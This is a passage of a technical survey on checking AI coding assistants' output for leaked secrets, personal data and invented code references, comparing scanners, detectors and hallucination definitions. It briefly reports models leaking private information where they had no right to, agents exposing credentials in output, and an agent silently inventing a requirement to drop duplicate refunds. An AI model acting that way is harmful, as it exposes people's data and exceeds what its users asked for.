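Commit hashes are the best example of the problem. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, identifies each commit (a saved set of changes) by a hash, typically 40 hexadecimal digits long. These hashes are public and grant no access, but they typically score about 3.7 bits of entropy per character, so any threshold low enough to catch a random eight-character password also flags nearly every hash. GitHub's older tokens were also 40 hexadecimal characters long (GitHub, 2018), so neither entropy nor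 format can distinguish them from commit hashes.

### Context words

Words near a string can help identify it as a secret. A context rule might look for a quoted string assigned to a variable whose name contains "key", "secret" or "password". Mishra discovered the effect of the name by accident, when an early version of the test stored every key in a variable called `SECRET`. The scanner appeared to catch 100% of the keys because the name triggered its generic rules, even where the rule for that type of key had failed.

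Context rules catch secrets with no known format, but they also flag many placeholders, because tutorials and models store placeholders under the same variable names as real secrets. Most of the 1,380 conversations in the WildCode search were excluded for this reason. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* warns that its rules for secrets not tied to a provider, such as private keys, often produce false positives.

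### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier uses both the string and the text around it. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used 761 regular expressions to find candidates, then gave a language model each candidate with 200 characters of surrounding code. The best model was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on labelled examples. On 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, it missed 37 secrets and raised 4 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached only 0.79, even with several examples in the prompt.

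Half of the test candidates were real secrets, which flatters the precision. The 3,000 came from SecretBench, a larger collection in which 15,084 of 97,479 candidates, or 15%, are real. The formula for precision gives these results if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same:

| Share of candidates that are real secrets | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 99.7% |
| 15% (SecretBench) | 98.5% |
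| 1% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 27% |

So the effect is small at SecretBench's own ratio and serious only where real secrets are rare, as they may be in a coding assistant's output. The false-alarm rate behind these figures is uncertain, though, because the test produced only four false alarms.

I worry more about two other features of the test. SecretBench's 15,084 real secrets include only 4,457 different ones, so a random split could have put copies of the same key in both the training and test data. The test also leaves out any secrets that none of the 761 expressions matched.

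Classifiers often do worse on new material. The WildCode placeholder classifier was 99.7% accurate on synthetic strings, but 98 of the 209 real conversations left after it filtered out placeholders contained no actual secret. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open model that marks secrets and personal data, had 96.5% recall but only 75% precision, counted by token, on a dataset of credentials in code. Its recall also depends heavily on context. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in synthetic sentences the filter caught 71% of secrets when a phrase before the secret identified it, 42% when the phrase came after, and 36% when there was no such phrase.

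### Asking the provider

The most direct test is a live check, which uses the key to send the provider a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the provider accepts the request, that is very strong evidence that the string is a real secret.

Testing whether a key works requires sending it to the provider that issued it, and the key's prefix doesn't always identify that provider. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* gives the example of `sk-`, which both DeepSeek and older OpenAI keys use. If the scanner picks the wrong provider, it sends a working key to another company. Even if it picks the right one, the test uses the key without its owner's permission if the key belongs to somebody else, and the request may set off the provider's security alerts.

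A failed live check is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the key may have expired or may work only from inside the company's network. Many secrets have no live check, since someone has to build and maintain a separate one for every provider. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report from a company that sells secret scanning, counts more than 1,270 providers with their own keys. It estimates that a team dealing only with confirmed live keys would ignore 46% of its critical secrets. However, about 10% of live keys do little harm, for instance because they open only a test system.

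The key in the invoice reply is a hard case if one takes its text literally, as a live key that happens to read `EXAMPLE-KEY-NOT-REAL`:

| Detector | What it has to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pattern and checksum | No known prefix or length | No alarm |
| Entropy | 3.48 bits per character, less than a typical commit hash | Depends on the threshold |
| Context words | A quoted string in a variable called `API_KEY` | Alarm |
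| Trained classifier | A suspicious variable name, but a value that reads like a placeholder | Probably no alarm |
| Live check | No sign of which provider issued the key | Unknown |

Real API keys are usually random and often have a prefix, so most of these detectors would do better on them. But people leave live passwords such as "changeme" in place, and a filter that removes placeholders will remove those too. GitGuardian accepts a small risk of this in its filter to reduce false alarms.

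### How scanners compare

For years, researchers had no public set of labelled secrets for testing scanners, until *SecretBench* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023) provided one drawn from 818 public GitHub repositories. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) used it to test nine scanners. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, followed by Gitleaks with 46% and an unnamed commercial tool with 25%. Gitleaks had the highest recall, 88%, followed by SpectralOps with 67% and TruffleHog with 52%. No tool did well on both measures, and more than half of Gitleaks' alarms were wrong.

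Basak and colleagues traced the false alarms to overly general patterns and poor use of entropy. The largest group of candidates in SecretBench is random strings and identifiers such as commit hashes, and more than 99% of that group are harmless. The tools missed secrets because of faulty patterns, missing rules, and skipped file types.

Later comparisons differ on how many false positives these tools produce. *Argus* (2025) counted 635 from Gitleaks, 370 from TruffleHog and 131 from Whispers, which reported fewer partly because it covers only some languages and types of secret. Mishra tested Gitleaks, TruffleHog and the home-made scanner on 400 synthetic keys of ten types and 700 harmless lines. The home-made scanner found every key but produced 17 false positives, while the other two produced none. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of the keys, depending on how realistic they were, and TruffleHog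 found 60%.

On 292,527 lines of real code, the scanners' ranking for false alarms reversed. The home-made scanner had the lowest rate of findings, partly because its settings excluded rule files and test data in Mishra's own project. All ten of its findings were false. On the three projects by other people, it raised 10 alarms, compared with 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog.

Mishra declined to rank the tools. Each tool found either all the keys of a given type or none of them, so the 400 keys amounted to only ten independent observations. The test layout also disadvantaged TruffleHog, which missed every Amazon Web Services key that appeared alone but found all of them when the matching secret key was in the same file. Mishra also ran TruffleHog without its live checks, which need network access.

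*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared tools on 194 real credentials collected from the JavaScript of 113 finished company web applications. A scanner called SecretSifter found 151 (78%), and the language model Claude Opus found 166 (86%). A language model had helped to compile the list of credentials, so the comparison may favour models. The paper on the scanner itself, *SecretSifter* (2026), acknowledges that its author developed some rules already knowing which types of credential the organisation in its own test used. Nobody else can repeat that test, because the credentials are real and the author can't publish them.

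The most useful test of a secret scanner for generated code is probably to run it on a sample of the assistant's own output, with placeholders and commit hashes left in.

### Leaks in AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian also has the largest set of data on whether coding assistants leak more secrets, though it sells scanning and so has an interest in alarming figures. In 2025, it found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

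GitGuardian looked most closely at Claude Code, whose commits it identified by a line naming Claude as co-author. Of these commits, 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of the commits scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone, and fell to 13 by December, which matched the human rate. The yearly average of 3.2% is higher than the August peak of 3.1%, so GitGuardian may have counted the monthly and yearly figures differently.

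Commit size confounds the comparison. From April, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one, so it would contain roughly twice as many leaks if the rate per line were the same. GitGuardian links the later decline to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But it also reports that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year, which could explain some of the fall. Elsewhere, however, it describes Claude Code's commits as still larger. The users changed too, as monthly commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

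The figures also don't separate the model's mistakes from the user's, such as when a developer pastes in a key, tells the agent to use it, and ignores a warning. The figures end in December 2025, so they don't cover models released since then.

AI tools also create new keys that people can leak. GitGuardian found about 1.28 million secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81%. It found another 24,008 in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and 2,117 of those worked. Users who follow popular setup guides put the key directly in the file, and a model that has learned from such guides will probably do the same.

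### Scanning at generation, commit and push

The earliest place to scan is the model's output, before anyone sees it or an agent writes it to disk. A check here can replace a secret key with code that reads it from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, so the key never enters the file. Streamed output makes this harder, because a key may arrive in pieces.

Scanning at this stage also covers text that never becomes part of a repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that agents can leak secrets through temporary output that nobody stores in a form a repository scanner could read. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes programs that print a credential to the screen, which puts it in the model's context, and it may then appear in a later reply. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents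 inside companies in 2025 happened entirely outside code, in chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira.

A pre-commit scan runs on the developer's machine and checks the changed lines before Git records them. It covers code whether a person or a model wrote it. But each developer has to install it, and anyone can skip it.

When a developer pushes commits to a shared server, the server can scan them and refuse the upload. GitHub calls this push protection. An organisation can apply it to everybody without relying on each person's setup, but it covers only certain types of key, and rules for new providers take time to arrive. GitGuardian gives this delay as one reason that 113,000 DeepSeek keys leaked in 2025. By the time of the push, the key is also in the developer's local history. Deleting it in a new commit isn't enough, because Git also uploads the old commit, which still contains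 the key, so the developer has to rewrite the old commit.

If a key has reached a public repository, the owner has to revoke it, meaning tell the provider to stop accepting it. Deleting the key or making the repository private is not enough, because other people may have copied the repository, and automated programs search public commits for keys. GitGuardian found keys in company systems that were open to the internet by mistake, and some of those keys still worked after the owners had closed off access. Normally the owner creates a new key, switches the application to it, revokes the old one, and then checks the provider's logs for use by strangers.

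Many owners never revoke leaked keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the leaked secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. One reason is that a company may have copied the same key into several programs and build systems, and revoking it breaks any that someone forgot to update.

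## Finding personal data in generated output

`send_invoice.py` also contains a comment with Jane's name and e-mail address. A leaked name is harder to change than a leaked key, which its owner can revoke. Names have no recognisable format, so a check for personal data depends more on the surrounding text than a check for secrets does.

### The law and the detector's list

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (*Chapter I*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text). A person is identifiable if somebody could work out who they are "directly or indirectly". According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide, *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)*, the test is whether anyone could do so by means reasonably likely to be used, so even a car's number plate can count.

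Detectors look for much less. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source library for finding and removing personal data, searches for what Microsoft defines as a span of text that can directly identify an individual, such as a phone number. That leaves out most indirect identification. Suppose the assistant adds this comment to the billing application, with an invented postcode:

```
# Bug: woman in postcode ZZ1, born 1961-05-03, gets every invoice twice
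```

The comment has no name, number or address, but anyone with a list of local residents' names and birth dates could probably still identify the customer. If ZZ1 has 10,000 residents whose births are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, and about 84% of residents have a combination that nobody else in the area shares.

Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists dates and places but not a person's sex. (PII, "personally identifiable information", is the usual American term for personal data.) Adding sex to the list wouldn't solve the problem, because Presidio scores each match separately and has no step for assessing what several matches reveal together.

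### How Presidio reaches a verdict

In the source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, Presidio first runs a general language-processing model over the text, then passes the text to a set of recognisers, each of which detects one or more types of data.

For structured data such as bank account numbers, a recogniser uses a regular expression with a fixed score from 0 to 1, which is low if the pattern fits many harmless strings. Some recognisers also calculate a checksum, and Presidio raises the score to 1 if the match passes and drops the match if it fails. Names and places have no fixed pattern, so Presidio relies on named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses the surrounding sentence to label words as people, places and so on.

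Presidio next looks for context words near each match. In an example from Microsoft, a new recogniser for US zip codes gives "90210" a score of 0.01, since any five digits would fit. In the sentence "My zip code is 90210", the nearby words add 0.35. Presidio then raises the total from 0.36 to 0.4, the minimum for a match with supporting context. Finally, it removes duplicates, matches that score below a threshold, and values on the developer's allow list.

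The default threshold is 0, so Presidio returns even very weak matches unless the developer raises it. Tools built on Presidio often raise it. For example, deepset, whose Haystack framework includes a Presidio component, sets the threshold at 0.35 and suggests about 0.7 for developers who need high confidence in each match. Presidio would return the zip code at 0.35 but not at 0.7.

The choice of which types of personal data to look for matters as much as the threshold. CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews code changes, can run Presidio on every changed text file, but by default it looks only for card numbers, US social security numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and phone numbers, so it would miss Jane entirely. Developers can add e-mail addresses but not names, which aren't among the eight types CodeRabbit supports. However, a short list prevents many false alarms. Microsoft warns that a driver's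 licence number could be any nine-digit number and advises developers to remove recognisers they don't need.

### The Luhn checksum

Card numbers have a built-in test, the Luhn checksum, which catches most typing errors. PCI SSC's *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), from the card industry's standards body, describes the steps. Starting with the second digit from the right, double every other digit, and subtract 9 from any result with two digits. Then add everything up. The number is valid if the total is divisible by 10. (PCI SSC's wording is to subtract 9 from results "greater than 10", which would give the wrong total whenever a 5 is doubled.)

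For the well-known test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the sum is:

| Digits | How many | Each adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4, doubled | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The other doubled digits, all 1 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| The digits left alone, all 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Sum | 16 | | 30 |

The number passes the check, although it is only a test number. PCI SSC notes that the formula can't show whether a bank has issued a card.

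Passing the Luhn check is weak evidence that a string is a card number. For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit makes the Luhn sum divisible by 10, so one random string in ten passes. The checksum in a GitHub token is far harder to pass by chance. If an application prints 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers, about 100 will pass Luhn, though some of those won't start like a card number. Presidio gives the maximum score to any that also match its card pattern, so raising the score threshold can't remove these false alarms.

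The checksum can also make a detector miss a real leak. If the model copies a card number with one digit wrong, the number fails the checksum and Presidio drops it, even though the output still exposes the other 15 digits. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) therefore flags anything presented as a card number and leaves the checksum to a later step.

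### Detectors based on language models

Newer detectors replace most of the rules with a language model. Some are token classifiers, which read the text and give each token a label such as "name" or "none". Neighbouring tokens with the same label form a match. GLiNER models take the names of the data types to find as input, so a developer can ask for "patient number" without retraining. General chat models can be prompted to find personal data, but they don't always report each item's position correctly, so other software has to locate the item again before masking it.

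*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, 40 in each of 25 languages. The records covered 51 types of data. The most sensitive group included religion, health, criminal offences and date of birth. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the right text and had the right type.

| Detector | Method | F1 score, all types | Recall, most sensitive types |
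|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and named-entity recognition | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Model given the names of the types | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Token classifier | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted chat model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted chat model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

The two chat models led in every language. Their recall on partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, was 0.78 and 0.84, compared with 0.02 for Presidio. Vats and colleagues caution that synthetic text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real text does, which would help the language models.

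The scoring also gives credit for matches with the wrong boundaries. When a match had to cover exactly the right characters, the Privacy Filter's F1 score fell from 0.512 to 0.171. Boundary errors are tolerable in a check that only raises an alarm, but a check that masks the match may leave part of a surname visible.

Results for a single type of data vary widely between benchmarks. *PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten English datasets, reports F1 scores for Presidio of 0.31 for places, 0.13 for e-mail addresses and zero for card numbers. Yet in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), simple rules scored 100% on e-mail addresses and 95.5% on bank cards. Differences in labelling and matching probably explain much of the gap, since e-mail addresses are not that much harder to find in one dataset than in another. The zero for card numbers may be due to Presidio's checksum test, which rejects any synthetic number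 that fails it.

Hsu and Berlin found that one popular benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They had a language model relabel the benchmark under a rule that required the text to support each label. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the examples marked positive in either set of labels were positive only in the original set. Two other language models reviewed a sample of these disputed examples and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so some of the removed labels may have been right.

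Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold using 100,000 real chatbot conversations to keep false alarms low in practice. Their small 141-million-parameter model then had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels and 11 of 14 under their own labels.

Detection performance still varies by language. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports F1 scores from 0.739 to 0.880 across twelve languages for its own detector, and cites Korean and Japanese as evidence of uneven performance. Scores vary even more by type of text. The same detector scored 0.956 on one dataset and 0.590 on a dataset of credentials.

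### Real and invented details from training data

A model can generate a realistic e-mail address that was not in its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in seven older open models trained partly on e-mails from the energy company Enron. It compared the models' output with the addresses in those e-mails. Given 5,000 prompts such as "please send an email to", GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like e-mail addresses, of which only 27 were in the Enron data. If a detector had flagged every string, 1.7% of its flags would have been confirmed leaks, though some of the other addresses may belong to real people outside that data.

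Larger models leaked more e-mail addresses. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, with only a blank e-mail header, it produced 374 real addresses per run, or 7.5% of the addresses it wrote. Repetition in the training data mattered most. Across all runs, the models reproduced 0.2% (3 of 1,806) of the addresses that appeared once in the training data, but 27% of those that appeared at least 50 times.

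Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such studies often mistake guessing for memory. They gave multilingual models the text that came just before a real address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed only 1.1% of the e-mail addresses correctly. In those cases, the prompt already contained about 90% of the address on average, for example in the person's name. When they counted only prompts that had little overlap with the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in all 32 languages. The models also leaked very little when simply asked to list addresses.

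The blank header contained no names, so overlap with the prompt can't explain its results. GPT-J could still have guessed some addresses from a pattern such as `first.last@enron.com`, as Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge. But guessing alone would be unlikely to favour addresses that appeared often in training, so GPT-J had probably memorised many of the addresses it produced. The Enron data may be unusual, because signatures and quoted replies repeat the same addresses many times. Neither study tested a current commercial model.

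For an output check, the cause makes little difference. A correct guess exposes a real person's address just as a memory does.

### Why finding a name doesn't settle the matter

Even a perfect detector would raise alarms about many names that should stay where they are:

| Case | What a detector finds | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A letter the user requested, with the user's own address at the top | An address | Whether the user is the one who will send it |
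| A minister's name in an answer about a new law | A name | Whether the information concerns the minister's public role |
| "Copyright 2019 Jane Placeholder" in a licence file | A name | Whether Jane wrote the code |
| Invented customers in a test file | Names, addresses and card numbers | Whether any record came from a real customer |
| A fictional embezzler who shares a real accountant's name | A name | Whether readers would think the story is about the accountant |

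Masking the author's name in a licence file could do real harm, because many open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the copyright notice. Whether to mask a government minister's personal data depends on the detail, since voters need the minister's name but not their home address.

Test data is easier to recognize when an official list of it exists. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector in its Purview security product that ignores the card numbers banks reserve for testing. Presidio can also ignore these numbers if the developer adds them to its allow list. No such list exists for fictional people, so a check has to compare customers in the output with the company's real database, which it may not have permission to read.

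The embezzler case is harder still, because a web search for the name would find the accountant but wouldn't show that the story is about them. A false story can still be personal data, since the GDPR's definition doesn't require the information to be true.

Developers of detectors disagree about where to decide what counts as private. Hsu and Berlin flag every identifier that is clear from the text and let the application choose which ones matter. OpenAI's Privacy Filter builds that judgement into the model. The SPY benchmark labels details as personal data only if they belong to the author of the text. Hsu and Berlin's approach suits generated code better, because a company can write different rules for licence files and customer e-mails without retraining the detector.

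### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, gives a more systematic way to write such rules. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information follows the norms of its setting. *IDP-Bench* (2026) lists the elements that decide this: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared.

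Jane gave the company her e-mail address so that it could send her invoices. The billing program uses the address for that purpose when it puts it in the "to" field of her invoice. If the assistant copies the same address into a code comment, everyone who can read the repository can see it. A detector that looks only for the person and the type of information will give the same result in both cases, because neither has changed. Presidio's main function has inputs for the text, its language and the types to look for, but none for the recipient or the purpose.

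Language models can take the setting into account, but they often misjudge it. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes simulated conversations between two models, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders gave the information to seekers who needed it and had a right to it, but also to seekers who had no right to it. *IDP-Bench* cites an earlier test, PrivacyLens (2024), in which leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions. Models also often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it, so a model may break a privacy rule that it can explain.

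The risk of leaking personal data is high when a model works from retrieved documents, which usually contain more than the answer needs. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) tested workplace agents that used such documents, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning solved the problem. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents operating ordinary computer applications and traced leaks to output that included more than the task required. If the billing assistant retrieves Jane's whole customer record to fix her duplicate invoice, a check could compare the reply with the fields needed for the fix.

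A model that checks output for personal data should be given the text's destination and a rule such as "a customer's contact details may appear in messages to that customer but never in source code". *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a benchmark of 44,000 synthetic dialogues and e-mails on which models were much better at judging information flows when the relevant norm was written out.

Somebody still has to write the rule, and people often disagree about what violates privacy, as *Say Something Else* (2026) notes. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that most attempts to apply the theory use fixed norms taken from laws, surveys or the researchers' own judgement, whereas the theory is about how norms fit the roles and values of a particular setting. Rules are much easier to write for source code, where customer details almost never belong,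 than for a general chatbot.

### Masking, placeholders, tokens and refusal

Once a check decides that a detail shouldn't appear, it has to do something about it. Suppose the assistant has written this into a program that sends invoices:

```
contacts = {
    "Jane Placeholder": "jane.placeholder@example.com",
    "Omar Placeholder": "omar.placeholder@example.com",
}
```

Masking replaces each character of the detected personal data with an asterisk. A consistent placeholder replaces a name such as "Jane" with the same label, `PERSON_1`, wherever it occurs. A reversible token works the same way, but the software keeps a table so it can restore the original. Refusal blocks the whole reply.

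| Action | How it can break the program | How it can leave Jane identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Both names become the same 16 asterisks, and Python silently keeps only the second entry | Other details about her remain |
| Consistent placeholder | The names stay distinct, but the mail server rejects `EMAIL_1` as an address | Everything written about `PERSON_1` remains linked |
| Reversible token | If the model later changes `PERSON_1` to `Person 1`, the software can't restore the name | Anyone with the table can look her up |
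| Refusal | The file is missing | "I can't share Jane's address" may confirm that she is a customer |

The masked file still parses, so a syntax check won't detect the lost entry. The failure is more obvious when the value is outside quotation marks. If a check changes `account = 12345678` to `account = <ACCOUNT>`, Python reports a syntax error. In test files, it is usually safer to replace a real value with an invented one in the same format, such as a reserved card number, than to mask it or use a placeholder.

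Some tools also offer hashing, which turns a value into a fixed code that nobody can directly reverse. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and models, offers it alongside masking, replacement and a reversible mode. Hashing gives weak protection to short values. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches, unless the hash depends on a secret key.

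Under the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, replacing personal data with reversible tokens counts as pseudonymisation if the company keeps the table separately and protects it. The data remains personal data for the company. Whether it is also personal data for someone without the table depends on how easily that person could identify Jane. The EU's highest court confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, according to Legiscope's *What Is Personal Data Under GDPR?*

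None of these actions helps with the comment about the woman in ZZ1 if the detector doesn't flag it. If a check detects such a combination of details, it can make them less exact instead of removing them. Replacing the full birth date with the year 1961 would reduce the number of possible combinations from 58,400 to 80 × 2 = 160, so about 60 of the 10,000 residents would fit the description.

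## What counts as an invented reference

`send_invoice.py` imports `get_invoice_email` from `billing/customers.py`, which has no such function. The import is valid Python and contains no secret or personal data, so the checks described so far would pass it. Researchers usually call this kind of mistake a hallucination, but some also use the word for slow code and missing brackets, so an output check needs a narrower term.

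A reference is invented if it points to something that had never existed when the model wrote the output and that the output itself doesn't create. The thing must exist in the place the reference gives. Many other projects may have a `get_invoice_email`, but this import would work only if there were one in `billing/customers.py`. A reference also remains invented if someone creates its target later. If an attacker registers `example-invoice-mailer` next week, a lookup will find a package, but the model still invented the name.

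### Similar faults that need different repairs

The examples in this table are variations on the billing application:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | `get_invoice_email`, which `billing/customers.py` has never contained | Find the function that does the job, or write one |
| Ordinary bug | `find_billing_contact(customer_id + 1)`, which returns the wrong customer's address | Correct the logic |
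| Stale reference | `lookup_contact`, the old name of `find_billing_contact` | Use the new name |
| Real thing, not declared | `import requests`, a popular package missing from `requirements.txt` | Add it to the file |
| Real thing of the wrong kind | A line in `requirements.txt` for `json`, which comes with Python and isn't a package to install | Delete the line |
| Real source, unsupported claim | A link to the mail provider's actual page on attachments, which gives a limit of 5 MB, not 10 | Correct the number |

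A simple lookup can't always tell these faults apart. It finds neither `get_invoice_email` nor `lookup_contact` in the current code, and only the project's history shows that `lookup_contact` once existed. `requests` is on PyPI but missing from the project's own list, so the result depends on which of the two the check uses.

An invented name can also match a real package by coincidence. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a `pywfm`, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015, so an existence check would pass the recommendation.

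### The perfect-debugger test

*Refusing the Impossible* proposes separating hallucinations from errors by whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting program that stops one item too early contains an error, because the algorithm is real and only a boundary has to change. An import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, which doesn't exist, is a hallucination, because the developer has to replace the import.

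The test is harder to apply to a wrong argument name. Suppose the assistant writes `find_billing_contact(client_id=7)`, but the function's parameter is `customer_id`. The function is real, so renaming the argument looks like ordinary debugging, but *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* counts nonexistent parameters as hallucinations. That is the more useful choice for an output check, which can look up the function's definition and find that `client_id` isn't one of its parameters.

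A call to a function that a library removed two versions ago counts as a hallucination under the test, because someone debugging the code would have to replace the call. But the model didn't make up the name. The test checks only whether a reference exists now, so it can't separate stale references from invented ones. The result also depends on the installed version, because the call still works in a project that uses the old one. A deprecated function, which a library's developers advise against using but haven't removed, still exists, so calling it doesn't count as a hallucination.

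A third difficult case is a reference to a file that the same change will create. The assistant might add `import billing.templates` to one file and then create `billing/templates.py`. A check that runs between these steps will report the module as missing, even though the import will work once the change is complete. The check should therefore examine the project as it will be after the whole change.

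*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The tool requires a file to exist if the action reads it, but usually requires only the parent folder to exist if the action creates it. Even so, files that the action or an earlier step would generate were among the main causes of its false alarms.

The weak point of the perfect-debugger test is its idea of what code depends on. For example, replacing `get_invoice_email` with `find_billing_contact` changes only one name, and many programmers would call that debugging. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the language model used as a judge disagreed with human labels on 8 of 138 responses, mostly where a model had used a real package but invented part of its interface.

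### Whether every error is a hallucination

Published taxonomies disagree most about how many ordinary errors to count as hallucinations. *CodeTD* (2026), which tries to detect bad code without running it, has one of the widest definitions, which covers any code that doesn't solve the task, whatever the cause. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) also includes syntax errors, crashes, wrong results and even working code that is hard to maintain.

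Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, sort hallucinations by whether the code conflicts with the task, with facts about the world or the libraries it uses, or with the surrounding project. Conflicts with the task were the largest group, at 43.5%, and included insecure, slow and untidy code. That figure is out of date because it comes from six older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

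Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, use a similar division, with 12 specific types, but exclude syntax errors and faulty reasoning. They count only a direct conflict with the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge as a hallucination. In one of their examples, the task gives the second number of a sequence as 3. A program that sets it to 1 contains a hallucination, while one that starts correctly but tries to use a later number before calculating it is wrong but doesn't contain a hallucination. By their definition, working code can also contain hallucinations, such as useless statements.

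*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 60 studies, defines hallucinations as output that relies on fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements. But one of its examples is a program that uses bubble sort when the user wanted merge sort, and both are real algorithms. The review lists how to distinguish hallucinations from mistakes as an open problem.

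Other definitions focus on fabrication but differ in what a model can fabricate. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, include made-up requirements, such as when an agent decides to silently drop duplicate refund requests though nobody wanted that. A lookup in a repository or registry would not find this fault. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) found earlier categories too broad for automatic checking and divided invented names by how hard they are to look up. Searching the documentation is enough to find a made-up constant such as `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, but to find a made-up method, the tool must first work out what type of object the code is using.

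The definition largely determines how useful lookups seem. *CodeTD* attributes about 78% of incorrect code to logical errors and concludes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, is of little help. Shan and colleagues counted only actions that assumed something false about their surroundings. Of 9,595 such actions, 43% involved files and folders, and 42% involved Python modules and the names in them, most of which software can look up. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different sets of faults. A claim that a method cuts hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless "hallucination" is defined.

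### Why models invent names

One explanation is that models complete names by convention. Real code contains many functions with names like `get_customer_email`, so a model may give `get_invoice_email` a high probability whether or not it exists. Some real mistakes fit this pattern, such as one Shan and colleagues describe, in which an agent imported `env` from a module that offers only `Env`.

*Refusing the Impossible* provides indirect evidence, because the false names it tested came from the user's request and not from the model. Models went along with a misspelled name of a real package 14% of the time, but with a correctly spelled name of a fictional npm package 94% of the time. This suggests that models are much more likely to accept a false name when it is plausible.

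Another explanation is that private code was absent from the training data. If that were the whole problem, putting the documentation in the prompt should solve it. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports that models given the exact specifications of the private functions they needed still often called them incorrectly. Training the models on synthetic examples of the library in use helped substantially. These results only partly test the explanation, because an incorrect call doesn't always contain an invented name.

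Stale and deprecated names come mainly from outdated training data. GPT-3.5, now an older model, used deprecated functions in 37.4% of its calls, according to a study cited in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026). That paper targets the suspected cause by training models to forget deprecated functions, then measures whether they write the current ones and keep their other abilities. Specifying the version in the prompt doesn't reliably fix the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study in which leading models succeeded at version-specific tasks only 48% to 51% of the time.

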